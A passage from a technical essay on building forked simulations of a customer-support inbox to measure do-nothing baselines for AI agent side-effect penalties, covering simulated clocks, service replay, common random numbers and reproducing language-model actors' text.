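The three sets of timings come from different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But even three seconds is short compared with the time language models take to write a simulated morning of emails, so speed is unlikely to stop anyone from forking a support inbox.

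Models and services outside the sandbox, on somebody else's computers, are a bigger obstacle because none of the three systems can save their internal state. The company that runs the model may update it between the two runs or store its own memory of a conversation. It may also limit usage, so heavy use by one branch slows the other. Running the customer's model on the designer's own machines would remove much of this uncertainty.

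Requests in progress at the fork need particular care, because duplicating a process with open network connections leaves the copy with half-open connections and locks that nothing will release. DeltaBox avoids this by keeping its model connections in a separate proxy, which holds any reply until the agent resumes. Dong and colleagues also say that a system can resend a language-model request after a restore. That is fine for repairing software, but in a do-nothing comparison, a repeated request is a new random draw. If the environment is forked at nine o'clock, while the customer's model is halfway through an email, nothing the agent does after nine can influence that email, so both branches should receive the same one. If each branch repeats the request instead, the customer may be patient in one and furious in the other before the agent has done anything. To prevent this, the designer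 can wait for the email before saving the state, or deliver a copy of the same email to each branch.

### What moves the idle branch forward

An idle branch might not advance at all after the restore. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark, the agent and the simulated user take turns, and every turn must be a message or a tool call, so neither can choose to do nothing. The simulated user in *ToolTurns* writes only after the agent has sent a message or declared that it has finished. If the support inbox worked this way, the idle branch would stay at nine o'clock.

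One remedy is a simulated clock that runs whether or not the agent acts, as in *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta. Scheduled events arrive on time, and an agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits for a set period or until the next notification. While the agent waits, the simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario of several hours takes minutes. But in ARE's smartphone environment, the clock stops after the agent reports back to the user and restarts when the user replies, so a do-nothing policy has to keep calling the waiting tool instead of ending its turn.

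The clock in SCLATE runs in real time while the agent or a background job is working, and otherwise jumps to the next event. Jung and colleagues tested whether these jumps change results by running 50 scenarios from Gaia2, a benchmark built on ARE, seven times on each of three set-ups. Runs on SCLATE disagreed with runs on the original software about as often as runs on the same software disagreed with each other, so skipping idle time did no obvious harm. A jump is safe only when nothing can add an event before the next scheduled one. A simulated colleague played by a language model could add one while it is still writing, so the clock must not jump until that model finishes.

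Computer speed can also affect timing. In ARE, the agent's thinking uses up simulated time, so a designer must match the branches by clock time rather than by number of steps. Simulators for voice agents keep computing delays from affecting the user's timing. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) pauses its clock while a model writes the user's words and turns them into speech, so a busy server doesn't make the user seem slow. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) advances its simulation in 200-millisecond steps, whether or not anyone is speaking. In one of its example calls, the user speaks again after the agent fails to answer for five seconds.

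Written conversation has no audible silence, and a clock alone does not prompt the customer's model to write. A second remedy is to send the model an explicit "no reply" event. *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) includes the agent's response time in the conversation text given to its simulated user. A designer could extend this to cases where no answer came. *DuplexWorld* (2026), another voice benchmark, has a marker for silence and accepts an agent's failure to respond as a valid result, but reruns a test when the infrastructure fails. A do-nothing comparison must also separate inaction from infrastructure failure, because a crashed simulation looks much like an idle agent.

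The designer can also set a time-out, which ends the idle branch after a period without activity, or a hand-over, which passes the ticket to a human. These choices produce different baselines even without randomness. In the example of the customer who paid 40 euros twice, the colleague reaches the ticket at eleven and closes it without a refund, unless something else happens first. The penalty is again one point for each of the three records (ticket, refund and account) that differs from the idle branch. The careful agent ends the morning with the ticket closed, the refund paid and the account active. The careless agent ends it with the ticket open, the refund unpaid and the account inactive. The figures below come from this invented case.

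| Remedy | What happens in the idle branch | Penalty for the careful agent | Penalty for the careless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clock only | The colleague closes the ticket at eleven, and the customer gets no refund but keeps the account. | 1 | 2 |
| "No reply" event at ten | The customer closes the account. The colleague sees this and leaves the ticket open, with no refund. | 3 | 0 |
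| Time-out at half past nine | The run ends with the ticket open, no refund and the account active. | 2 | 1 |
| Hand-over at half past nine | A human supervisor pays the refund and closes the ticket, and the customer keeps the account. | 0 | 3 |

Krakovna described the baseline as what happens by default, not what should happen. If the real company passes unanswered tickets to a supervisor after half an hour, the simulation should include that hand-over. The hand-over gives the most sensible penalties, but if the designer added it only to keep the simulation moving, the agent is being compared with a competent employee. Similarly, a "no reply" event is reasonable if real customers would notice the silence, and its timing should follow how long they usually wait.

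The time-out is the hardest to defend because it compares the company at half past nine with the company at noon, and so counts against the agent anything that would have happened in between. Ending both branches at half past nine fixes the mismatch but misses any damage that appears later.

The designer must apply the chosen rule in both branches. If an hour of silence triggers a "no reply" event only in the idle branch, the event becomes part of the measured effect.

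### Recording and replaying service responses

To keep the refund service's random failures from causing differences between the branches, a designer could record its responses in one branch and replay them in the other. *Good to Go* (2026) notes that programmers have long used this technique for debugging and for testing web software. During the first run, a recorder stores each request with its response. When the same request appears in the second run, the recorder returns the stored response without calling the service, so a call that failed in the first run also fails in the second.

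The two branches make different requests once the agent acts. Suppose the recording comes from the acting branch, where the agent called the refund service. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying agents' runs, stops by default if a request has no recorded response or if a recorded response goes unused. The idle agent never calls the refund service, so the service's recorded response would go unused and the replay would fail, even though the idle agent had behaved correctly.

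Other systems can also respond to requests that don't exactly match a recorded one. *Firefly* (2026) returns the stored response when a request is identical to a recorded one, uses a language model to handle near matches, and rejects requests that mean something different. In its tests, 78.9 per cent of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) finds the eight most similar recorded calls and has a language model write a plausible response based on them. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) looks for a recording first, then tries the real service, and uses GPT-4o as a substitute if neither is available.

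These methods keep the run going, but they give one branch genuine responses and the other some invented ones. Any difference this causes looks like an effect of the agent. Falling back on the real service could be worse, because an idle branch might then trigger a real refund.

A recorded response can be wrong for the idle branch even when the request matches exactly. Suppose that in the acting branch the agent pays the refund at 9:05. At 9:20 the colleague looks up the account, and the service reports that the customer has received 40 euros. In the idle branch the colleague sends the same request, so the recorder returns the same response, even though nobody has paid the refund. The colleague then closes the ticket and the customer never gets the money, so the agent's action has affected the do-nothing baseline.

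If a service's answers depend on earlier actions, running a simulated version inside the sandbox is safer, because its database then forks with everything else. Replay is still useful for answers that neither branch can change, such as the day's exchange rate. Replaying a customer's recorded words has the same weakness as replaying the account lookup. An email thanking the agent for a refund makes no sense in a branch where the agent never issued one.

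## Why the same random seed does not give both branches the same luck

A fork copies the state of the environment's random-number generator along with everything else, so both branches start from the same seed and the same position in the random sequence. Within minutes, the branches can still get different random outcomes for events such as when tickets arrive, how long an email takes, and whether a refund call fails. This can happen even in an environment without any language models. How a model samples its words is a separate problem.

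### One extra draw

A simulator's random numbers come from a fixed calculation. DSOL's *Random Numbers*, a documentation page for a simulation library, explains that the seed determines the first number and that each later number follows from the ones before it. The seed therefore determines the whole sequence, but the program gives the next number to whichever part of the simulation needs one, so no number is reserved for a particular part, such as the refund service.

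Suppose a refund call fails if its random draw is below 0.1 (the figures in this example are invented). After the fork at nine o'clock, the agent emails another customer to answer an unrelated question about opening hours. The simulated mail server draws a random delivery time for that email, so this branch makes one more draw than the idle branch. Everything else about the morning is the same.

| Position in the list | Number | Use in the idle branch | Use in the acting branch |
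|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | The colleague opens the refund ticket after 13 minutes. | The agent's email takes 4 seconds. |
| 2 | 0.71 | The account page loads in 7 seconds. | The colleague opens the refund ticket after 21 minutes. |
| 3 | 0.88 | The refund call works. | The account page loads in 9 seconds. |
| 4 | 0.06 | The next ticket arrives after 4 minutes. | The refund call fails. |
| 5 | 0.35 | (the next event) | The next ticket arrives after 21 minutes. |

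The refund fails only in the branch where the agent acts, so the agent appears to have cost a customer 40 euros by telling someone else when the shop opens.

Buffalo and colleagues trace the same fault in a small epidemic program. The program draws a random number to decide whether the first person catches the disease and, if so, a second number for the incubation time. Then it moves on to the second person. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program skips the incubation draw, so the second number in the list decides whether the second person is infected, instead of the third. One person's infection now causally affects another's through the program's position in the list, which doesn't represent anything in the epidemic.

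Even minor steps in a simulation can use extra random draws. Cornejo, Mayorga and Lich (2014), in *Creating Common Patients and Evaluating Indiviual Results*, describe a cancer-screening simulation in which an intervention first checks whether a person is eligible. The check uses random numbers, so all of that person's later events get different numbers than in the baseline, even if the intervention then changes nothing. With some sampling methods, the number of draws also depends on the distribution's parameters. An agent that only lengthens the average delay could therefore change which random numbers later events get, without adding any event.

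Each branch is still a good simulation on its own, but the random draws no longer match between branches, and the effect on the comparison is hard to predict. Buffalo and colleagues warn that misaligned draws can even make the two branches' outcomes negatively correlated, in which case reusing the seed makes the measured difference noisier than two independent runs would.

Reusing a seed sometimes still makes the estimated difference between branches more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Across 22 shared seeds, outcomes under the two policies had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. For policies trained to balance GDP and equality, the estimated effect on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, had a 95 per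 cent interval from −0.052 to −0.027 with paired seeds. Treating the same 44 runs as independent widened the interval to between −0.097 and 0.018, which includes zero.

But Sharma's seeds also fix each economy's starting conditions, which a fork gives both branches whether or not their later draws match. The outcomes are also averages over many households and a long period, and such averages can rise and fall together even when individual events don't correspond. That correlation helps little if the penalty depends on one customer's refund.

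One workaround keeps the single list but controls how the program uses it. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* arranges its code so that two runs with the same seed have the same generator state at all analogous points. For the inbox, this could mean drawing a delivery time in the idle branch too and discarding it. This is manageable with a dozen interventions known in advance, but an agent in training may do anything at any moment, so the programmer would have to foresee every draw it could trigger.

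### Separate streams for separate decisions

A better remedy is to stop unrelated decisions from drawing on the same list of random numbers. Cornejo and colleagues give each major process in their simulation its own stream, so an eligibility check no longer changes the random numbers used for tumour growth. They also determine as many events as possible before the run begins. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) uses a similar method in a model of social learning. It generates one reward draw and one decision draw for every individual and trial in advance, and each version of the model looks up the draws it needs. This works well when the number of individuals and trials is known beforehand.

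Giving each broad class of event its own random stream solves only part of the problem. Suppose all refund calls share one stream, and the agent makes a refund call for another customer at 9:05. The colleague's call at 9:20 then takes the second number in that stream, whereas in the idle branch it takes the first.

The evidence on sharing only some of the random draws is mixed. *Variance Reduction When Comparing Policies in Cohort Simulations* (Shechter, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2004) simulated 10,000 HIV patients under two treatment policies. With no shared draws, the confidence interval for the difference in survival was ±0.35 years. Sharing only the draws that decided deaths narrowed it to ±0.18 years, and sharing every draw narrowed it to ±0.12. But Cornejo and colleagues cite work by Murphy and others in which full sharing reduced the variance by 93.7 per cent and partial sharing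 by only 5.6 per cent. A designer therefore can't assume that aligning a few important draws will give most of the benefit.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, divide the streams much more finely. Their setting is health simulation, where "agents" are simulated people. The method gives each person one number per decision per time step:

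1. Every decision, such as whether a person catches a disease, has its own stream. The program works out the stream's seed from the decision's label.
2. At each time step, the program resets the stream and jumps forward once for every step so far. It lands in the same place no matter how many numbers the earlier steps used.
3. The program draws a row of numbers, and each person takes the number at a fixed position, called a slot. If the row is 8, 4, 7, 4, 2, a person with slot 0 gets 8 and a person with slot 4 gets 2.
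4. A newborn gets a slot from its parent, so extra births elsewhere don't push it along the row.

Some events involve two people, such as one infecting the other. For these, Klein and colleagues mix the two people's own numbers, $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{XOR}(r_i \cdot r_j,\; r_i - r_j)}{M}$$

XOR compares two numbers in binary and marks the digits where they differ. Dividing by $M$, the largest 64-bit whole number, scales the result to between 0 and 1. The pair gets the same draw in both runs regardless of who else is present. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population, which adds a lot of computation when simulating a country but little when simulating an inbox.

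In the support inbox, one stream of random numbers would determine whether the refund call fails, and another would determine the mail server's delivery times. The agent's email about opening hours would then no longer affect the refund. Assigning random numbers by time step works less well here, because if the agent's activity delays the colleague's call from 9:20 to 9:25, the call falls in a different step and gets a different number.

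### Draws computed from an event's name

Instead of a list, Buffalo and colleagues use a counter-based generator, which calculates a random-looking number from a seed and an identifier. The same inputs always give the same number. The generator has no internal position to advance, so the program can generate the numbers in any order or skip some of them.

They call the property they want execution invariance. A simulator has it, for a given set of interventions, if any chance event that occurs in two scenarios receives the same noise value in both when they start from the same seed. Formally, there must be a fixed function $g$ such that

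$$U_e = g(s, \text{id}_e)$$

where $s$ is the seed, $U_e$ is the noise for event $e$, and $\text{id}_e$ is a name for the event that stays the same across scenarios and does not depend on what the program happened to do earlier.

For the support inbox, the code could look like this:

```
# The same seed and name always give the same number.
function draw(seed, name):
    return counter_based_generator(seed, hash(name))

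function email_seconds(seed, sender, thread, n):
    return 10 * draw(seed, ("email time", sender, thread, n))

function colleague_minutes(seed, thread):
    return 30 * draw(seed, ("colleague opens", thread))

function refund_fails(seed, thread, attempt):
    return draw(seed, ("refund fails", thread, attempt)) < 0.1
```

Here `thread` identifies a customer's complaint, `n` counts the sender's emails in it, and `attempt` counts the refund calls made for it. The agent's email about opening hours has a name that the idle branch never uses. The first refund call on the 40-euro complaint gets the same random number in both branches, so it has the same outcome.

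Speed is a minor concern. Buffalo and colleagues report that one generator of this type, Philox, is about half as fast as the widely used Mersenne Twister, while another, Threefry, is about 5 per cent faster. Computing the names takes additional time, but running a language model to play any simulated colleague will take far longer.

To detect violations, Buffalo and colleagues suggest running a placebo scenario that makes extra random draws but is otherwise identical to the baseline. In an epidemic simulation, this could be a vaccine with zero efficacy that still triggers a random check for each recipient. If any outcome changes, the two runs are no longer using the same draws for the same events. In the inbox, the agent could take an action that makes the simulator draw three numbers and discard them.

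The extra draws are essential because a placebo pair, which compares two idle branches, would not reveal this fault. Two idle branches with the same seed and no other source of variation make the same draws in the same order, even under a single generator.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the draws match across branches, as Buffalo and colleagues acknowledge. A refund call that fails one time in ten has the same outcome under two unrelated draws 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a shifted draw will often go unnoticed. A stricter check would record the name and value of every draw in both branches and compare the values.

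### Choosing the names

Buffalo and colleagues stress that no program can choose the names automatically, because naming an event means deciding what counts as the same event in two different histories. In their example, a patient has a clinic appointment with an infectious worker in one scenario and with a different worker, equally infectious and equally well protected, in the other. If the name refers to the appointment, both scenarios use the same random draw for the patient. If it refers to the pair of people, the second scenario uses a new draw, and the two outcomes can differ by chance.

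In the inbox example, suppose the agent calls the refund service at 9:05, while in the idle branch the colleague calls it at 9:20. The code above treats both calls as the first refund attempt on the complaint, so they share a random draw. This makes sense if failures come from the payment itself, such as an expired card. If the draw's name included the caller, the draws would be independent, and the two calls would have different outcomes 18 per cent of the time even though the agent and the colleague are equally competent. If failures come from outages, the name should refer to the minute of the call, and the agent can then really change the outcome by calling earlier.

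Names can also be too broad. If the code left the attempt number out of the name, every retry would reuse the random number that made the first call fail, and the customer would never get the refund. A name must not depend on anything the agent can change, unless the designer wants the draw to depend on it, as with an outage. For instance, including the number of open tickets would give the refund call a new draw whenever the agent closed an unrelated ticket. If a long queue makes failures more likely, it should raise the 0.1 threshold without changing the draw.

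Some events occur in only one branch. For example, the customer may send a second complaint only if nobody answers the first. The random draw for that email's delivery time has its own name in both branches, so leaving it unused in the acting branch does not misalign the other draws. But the delivery time still adds randomness to the do-nothing branch that no method can match in the acting branch, because the email is a consequence of the agent's silence.

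New tickets and new customers need more care, because programs usually number them in order of arrival. Vivarium's *Common Random Numbers*, the documentation of a health-simulation engine, gives the example of John Smith, the 500th person in the baseline, who is born two years after the start. In a scenario with doubled fertility, the 500th person arrives after one year, and John is roughly the 1,000th. If the engine identified people by order of arrival, someone else would get John's random numbers. Vivarium instead identifies people by characteristics chosen to be the same in both runs, such as entry time, age and sex. Buffalo and colleagues identify a child by its parent and its place among the parent's children.

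In the inbox, "ticket 13" is a bad name because one extra complaint in the acting branch renumbers every later ticket. "This customer's second complaint" is better. But it can still refer to different complaints in the two branches if the agent provokes an extra one from that customer, so a designer might also record what each complaint is about.

Finer names require fewer assumptions but match fewer events. Buffalo and colleagues note that with a sufficiently complex naming scheme, the comparison approaches one between independent runs, because no event in one branch has a counterpart in the other. CompetingClocks, another simulation tool, provides a practical check, described in its *Common Random Numbers* documentation. The tool records the generator's state for each event in a set of preliminary runs and later counts the events that have no record. If there are many, sharing noise will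 probably do little good.

*Resolving Structural Bias Due to Common Random Numbers When Simulating Events* (Ward and Resch, 2014) describes a subtler problem that remains even with correct names, when an event has several possible outcomes in no natural order. Suppose 40 per cent of customers complain by phone, 30 per cent by chat and 30 per cent by email. The program stacks these shares between 0 and 1 in that order and picks the channel whose range contains the random draw. The agent then posts a notice about long phone queues, and the shares become 20, 40 and 40 per cent. A customer whose draw is 0.3 moves from phone to chat, and one whose draw is 0.65 moves from chat to email, but with this order nobody moves from phone to email.

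The totals are right, but each customer's outcome depends on the order in which the outcomes are listed. In this invented example, 30 per cent of customers switch, although 20 per cent would have been enough to produce the new shares. A penalty that counts changed outcomes would therefore be 50 per cent larger than necessary. To fix this, Ward and Resch divide each outcome's share into pieces and scatter them at random between 0 and 1.

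### What aligned draws saved in health simulations

Klein and colleagues compared their method with a single generator with matched seeds, and measured how many fewer runs their method needed to estimate an effect with the same precision.

In one simulation, Klein and colleagues modelled severe bleeding after childbirth in a population resembling that of sub-Saharan Africa. They simulated 100,000 people 250 times, with and without a treatment package that is about 60 per cent effective. People were born and died but did not otherwise affect one another. For maternal deaths, aligning the random draws cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 36 when the package reached 10 per cent of births, but only by a factor of 4 when it reached 90 per cent.

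The saving would fall this way even if the random draws in the two runs were perfectly aligned. The runs would then differ only in the deaths that the package prevents, and the number of those deaths is itself random. When deaths are rare, the variance of that number is roughly proportional to the number prevented, so nine times the coverage leaves about nine times the variance. In misaligned runs, the noise comes from all maternal deaths and hardly changes with coverage. By this rough estimate, the saving should fall about ninefold, which matches the drop from 36 to 4.

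Another simulation followed HIV among 10,000 people, again 250 times, and compared continuing a male circumcision programme with stopping it. This was a harder test because an infection can pass the effects of a small change on to people the programme never reached. Circumcision reduced a man's risk of infection by 60 per cent. The saving depended heavily on how long Klein and colleagues ran the two scenarios.

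| Saving in runs for | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections averted | 24-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Deaths averted | 95-fold | 5.7-fold | 1.6-fold |

With the single generator, some comparisons gave a negative number of infections averted for a programme that protects men from HIV. This happened because the programme's presence changed which random numbers other people received, not because it infected anyone. An agent under a side-effect penalty could similarly be penalised for harm it didn't cause, and training would then push it away from a useful action.

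The saving shrinks over time because aligned draws guarantee equal luck only for events that both runs still share. If a man avoids infection in one run, he doesn't infect his partner, who then doesn't infect anyone else. After 50 years, many people face different risks in the two runs, so the same draw can produce different outcomes, and some people exist in only one run. Deaths probably stay comparable for longer because HIV takes years to kill. A larger intervention makes the runs diverge faster because it starts more of these chains at once.

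For do-nothing comparisons, this favours short horizons and small differences between the branches, such as when the branches differ by a single email and are compared at noon. But damage that takes a week to appear needs a week-long comparison. By then, many of the remaining differences are consequences of the agent's action within the simulation, but they may be impossible to foresee.

Sharing random draws may not help, even when done correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with an ordinary inventory model in which shared draws produced a negative correlation between policies and increased the variance. Giving each random input its own stream usually worked best, but not always. It is therefore worth running a small batch with shared draws and another with independent draws before choosing between them.

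Language-model actors limit how well any of this works, because the environment's random number generator does not produce their text. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) describes a simulated market with language-model traders, in which the recorded seed fixes the starting conditions and the order in which traders act, but not the text the models generate. Two runs with the same seed can therefore differ before the event under study. In the inbox example, the refund service may be set to fail on the colleague's first call in both branches, but the model playing the colleague may make that call in only one of them.

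## Reproducing what language-model actors would have said

Ideally, the colleague and the support customers would write the same emails in both branches, except where the agent's action gives them a reason to write something else.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that pick affects the scores for the next. Emails can differ between branches because the same request produces slightly different scores, because the software makes different random picks, or because the model starts to play a different sort of person.

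### Identical requests, different text

Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, most servers don't always return the same text for the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

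A simulated customer's email can depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. A server processes requests together in batches, which get larger with more traffic, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch. Many people blame the graphics processor, which runs calculations in parallel and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the programs that generate text almost never add numbers that way, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same answer each time.

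The scores change very little, and usually the same token is still chosen. When two tokens nearly tie, the choice can change, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post on the Lab's results, reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared their first 102 tokens, and at the 103rd, 992 continued one way and 8 the other. A two-line email might therefore come out the same every time, but a morning of emails probably won't, because each new request contains the text written so far. Gonuguntla similarly found that most coding agents left their original path at temperature 0.

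The branches also add to the server's load, so if both run at once on the same server, an extra email in the acting branch can change which requests are batched with one from the idle branch. The agent could then alter the do-nothing baseline without contacting anyone in it.

The remedy is to rewrite the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab calls such calculations batch-invariant and says that normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention need the change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, reports a match rate of 100 per cent with the new calculations and an overhead of about 34 per cent for full determinism. The overhead is a vendor's round figure and could be quite different on another model or machine. A different graphics processor or software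 version may still give different results, so both branches should run on the same kind of machine with the same software.

A designer who rents a model from a provider can't change how it does its calculations. Some providers accept a seed with each request, but *Batch-Invariant Kernels* notes that the same request will often produce different texts even with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0. The seed affects only random draws, not the model's scores, and at temperature 0 there are no random draws.

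When both branches send exactly the same request, the designer can solve part of the problem more simply by generating the reply once and delivering it in both. Unlike the refund service, a model that keeps no memory between requests has no records that could differ between the branches, so if the request contains everything the actor knows, a reply from one branch is also valid in the other. Customers whom the agent never affects will then write identical emails in both branches all morning. But the requests must match completely, so a prompt that mentions the number of open tickets will stop matching as soon as the agent closes one.

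### Giving two different requests the same luck

Once the agent has written to a customer, the customer's model reads different text in the two branches and its probabilities really do differ. Suppose a supervisor asks the customer whether they want to keep their account. The chance of "yes" is 0.6 in the idle branch and 0.7 in the acting branch. With independent draws, the answers differ in

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$$

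or 46 per cent of pairs. With shared noise, one threshold draw decides both answers, and they differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7. That happens in 10 per cent of pairs, the fewest that any coupling allows.

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens that have no natural order, so a single threshold won't do. The usual method is called Gumbel-max. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, write it as

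$$x = \arg\max_{v} \left(\lambda_v + U_v\right)$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $U_v$ is a separate random number for that token. The software adds the random number to the score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which one can produce by calculating $-\log(-\log R)$ from a uniform draw $R$. With noise of this shape, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.

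To share the noise, the designer saves the random number for every token at every position and uses the same numbers in both branches. The next table shows an example with two answers, "yes" and "no", where each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability. The noise is 0.10 for "yes" and 0.70 for "no".

| Branch | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −0.51 + 0.10 = −0.41 | −0.92 + 0.70 = −0.22 | No |
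| Acting | −0.36 + 0.10 = −0.26 | −1.20 + 0.70 = −0.50 | Yes |

This is one of the 10 per cent of pairs in which the answers differ. They differ only when the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by between 0.41 and 0.85. With only two options, Gumbel-max gives the same result as the single threshold.

Gumbel-max also avoids most of the problem Ward and Resch found with unordered outcomes. In the phone queue notice example, it would make only 20 per cent of customers switch channel, the minimum possible, instead of 30 per cent (arithmetic). It doesn't always reach the minimum. If the shares went from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 30, 50 and 20, about 23 per cent would switch when 20 per cent would be enough.

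The draws can come from the naming scheme that Buffalo and colleagues recommend, with each draw named by the customer, the email's place in the thread, the token's position and the token itself. The designer must see the model's scores and control how the software picks tokens, which in practice means running the model themselves. Many other noise models match the same probabilities as Gumbel-max, so what Gumbel-max implies about any single email remains an assumption.

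Pona and colleagues credit the use of this method on language models to Chatzi and co-authors and to Ravfogel and co-authors, who asked what a model would have written if its prompt or its internal workings had been different. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extend it to a model that controls something. An operator asks in plain words for a certain set-up of a 5G base station, a language model (Llama 3 8B) turns the request into settings, an emulated network runs with them, and the model reports the resulting speeds and delays. To work out what a different request would have led to, they do the following:

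1. They keep the noise that the model used for its original settings and report.
2. They estimate the network's own noise from what happened, using a neural network trained for the purpose.
3. They change the request and run the model again with its original noise, which gives new settings.
4. They run a simplified simulator of the network with the new settings and the estimated noise.
5. The model writes a new report, again with its original noise.

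Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted throughput was 0.15 with the replayed noise. Fresh runs, which used new noise, had an average error of 0.28 on the emulated network and 0.33 on the simplified simulator. The replay was therefore more accurate than a fresh run, even when the fresh run had the more accurate network. GPT-4, acting as a judge, picked the replayed report as the closest to the true one in 92 cases and the fresh run's report in the other 8.

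The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from sharing the language model's noise, because the method also reuses the network's noise. The task is a kind one, too. The model's settings are a short structured list, and each edited request changes only one or two of them, so most tokens stay in the same place. (A designer who builds the inbox can skip the estimation step by saving the environment's noise.)

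Because the noise estimate is uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues can also generate several candidate reports. They use 150 cases with known answers to decide which candidates to keep and when to stop, so that with high probability at least one closely matches the truth. For a side-effect penalty, generating several plausible emails for the do-nothing baseline would give a range of penalties.

### When the wording diverges

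Sharing random numbers token by token works as long as the text in both branches is nearly the same, but one added word can misalign the numbers, just as an extra draw does in an ordinary simulator. Suppose the customer writes "I would like to" in the idle branch and "I would still like to" in the acting branch, and the next word in each is either "close" or "keep". Counting one token per word, that word is the fifth in the idle branch and the sixth in the acting branch, so it is chosen with different random numbers. If the two words are equally likely in each branch, the customer's decision will differ between branches half the time, even though the agent has done nothing to affect it.

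Even a small difference in probabilities can change a long email. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of differing under shared noise, a 100-token email stays identical with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. Tokens after the first difference may or may not match again.

Pona and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the positions matched. Observing a token always makes the same token more likely in the imagined alternative, whatever it means there. In their example, a character in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the alternative story, the character meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the token noise therefore makes the cautious character more likely to confront the lion. If the alternative story has an extra option, the method has no noise for it.

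They propose sharing noise between meanings instead. In the adventure, the meaning of an action could be whether it is brave or cautious. For the customer's email, it could be whether the customer accepts the situation, asks again or closes the account. Their method for finding the email in the other branch would then go like this:

1. Label the email that the customer actually wrote.
2. Work out which values of the noise could have produced that label.
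3. Use those values to draw a label for the other branch.
4. Choose an email with that label from among the emails the model could write there, according to how likely each one is.

An expert can choose the labels, or another language model can look for categories. The method needs only samples of the model's text, so it would also work with a model the designer rents. It gives each action its ordinary probability when averaged over the noise, so sharing noise doesn't distort the typical customer.

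Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2-XL internally so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, then asked how the altered model would have written each of 250 biographies of men. Ideally, the person's profession would stay the same. The most likely profession changed in 40 per cent of cases with token-level sharing and in 4 per cent with shared meanings. In another experiment, they replaced the last token in the opening of a Reddit comment and checked whether the emotion of the continuation changed.

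| Model and labels | Emotion or category changed, shared tokens | Emotion or category changed, shared meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, fixed list of emotions | 32% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fixed list of emotions | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-2-XL, categories found by a model | 54% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, categories found by a model | 67% | 41% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because it selects text by profession or emotion and the test then measures whether the profession or emotion stayed the same. No one knows how often it should have changed, since a different prompt might be a good reason for a different emotion. Both models are small and weak by current standards, and neither test involved two people writing to each other over a morning.

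In a do-nothing comparison, the designer has access to both branches and could use a simpler version. At each point where the customer might write, the designer samples 50 possible emails in each branch and labels them. Suppose 12 of the 50 emails close the account in the idle branch, compared with 7 in the acting branch. One random draw, shared by both branches, then decides whether the customer leaves in each, and the simulation delivers a sampled email that matches the decision. With these invented counts, the customer's decision differs between branches in 10 per cent of pairs, compared with about 31 per cent if the draws were independent. Pona and colleagues didn't test this version, which requires 100 emails at each point instead of two.

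The choice of labels matters as much here as the choice of event names did for the refund service. If the only labels are "stays" and "leaves", the customer can still be furious in one branch and cheerful in the other despite the shared draw, and that tone may affect what the colleague does next. With dozens of labels, many will occur in only one branch, so the branches will have less to share.

### When the model plays a different person

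Even if the branches share all their randomness, the comparison can still be wrong. The instructions for the simulated customer might specify only that the customer is 34 and has paid 40 euros twice. The model fills in the rest from everything it has read, including the agent's messages. A long, technical reply from the agent may therefore lead the model to portray a customer who likes such replies.

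Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. Let $L$ be the traits that the instructions specify, $X$ the full set of traits, and $A$ the treatment, such as which of two assistants the user talks to. Drift occurs when

$$P(X \mid A=1, L) \neq P(X \mid A=0, L)$$

so that the two treatments end up being tried on different kinds of people. With real people, traits come before the experiment, and random assignment balances them between the groups. A language model meets the treatment first and infers the traits afterwards. It has learned from records in which different people chose different treatments, so the treatment works as a clue to who the person is.

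An invented example shows how much damage this can do. In it, half of real customers are patient and half are impatient, and a polite reply makes either kind 10 percentage points less likely to leave.

| Customer | Chance of leaving after silence | Chance of leaving after a polite reply |
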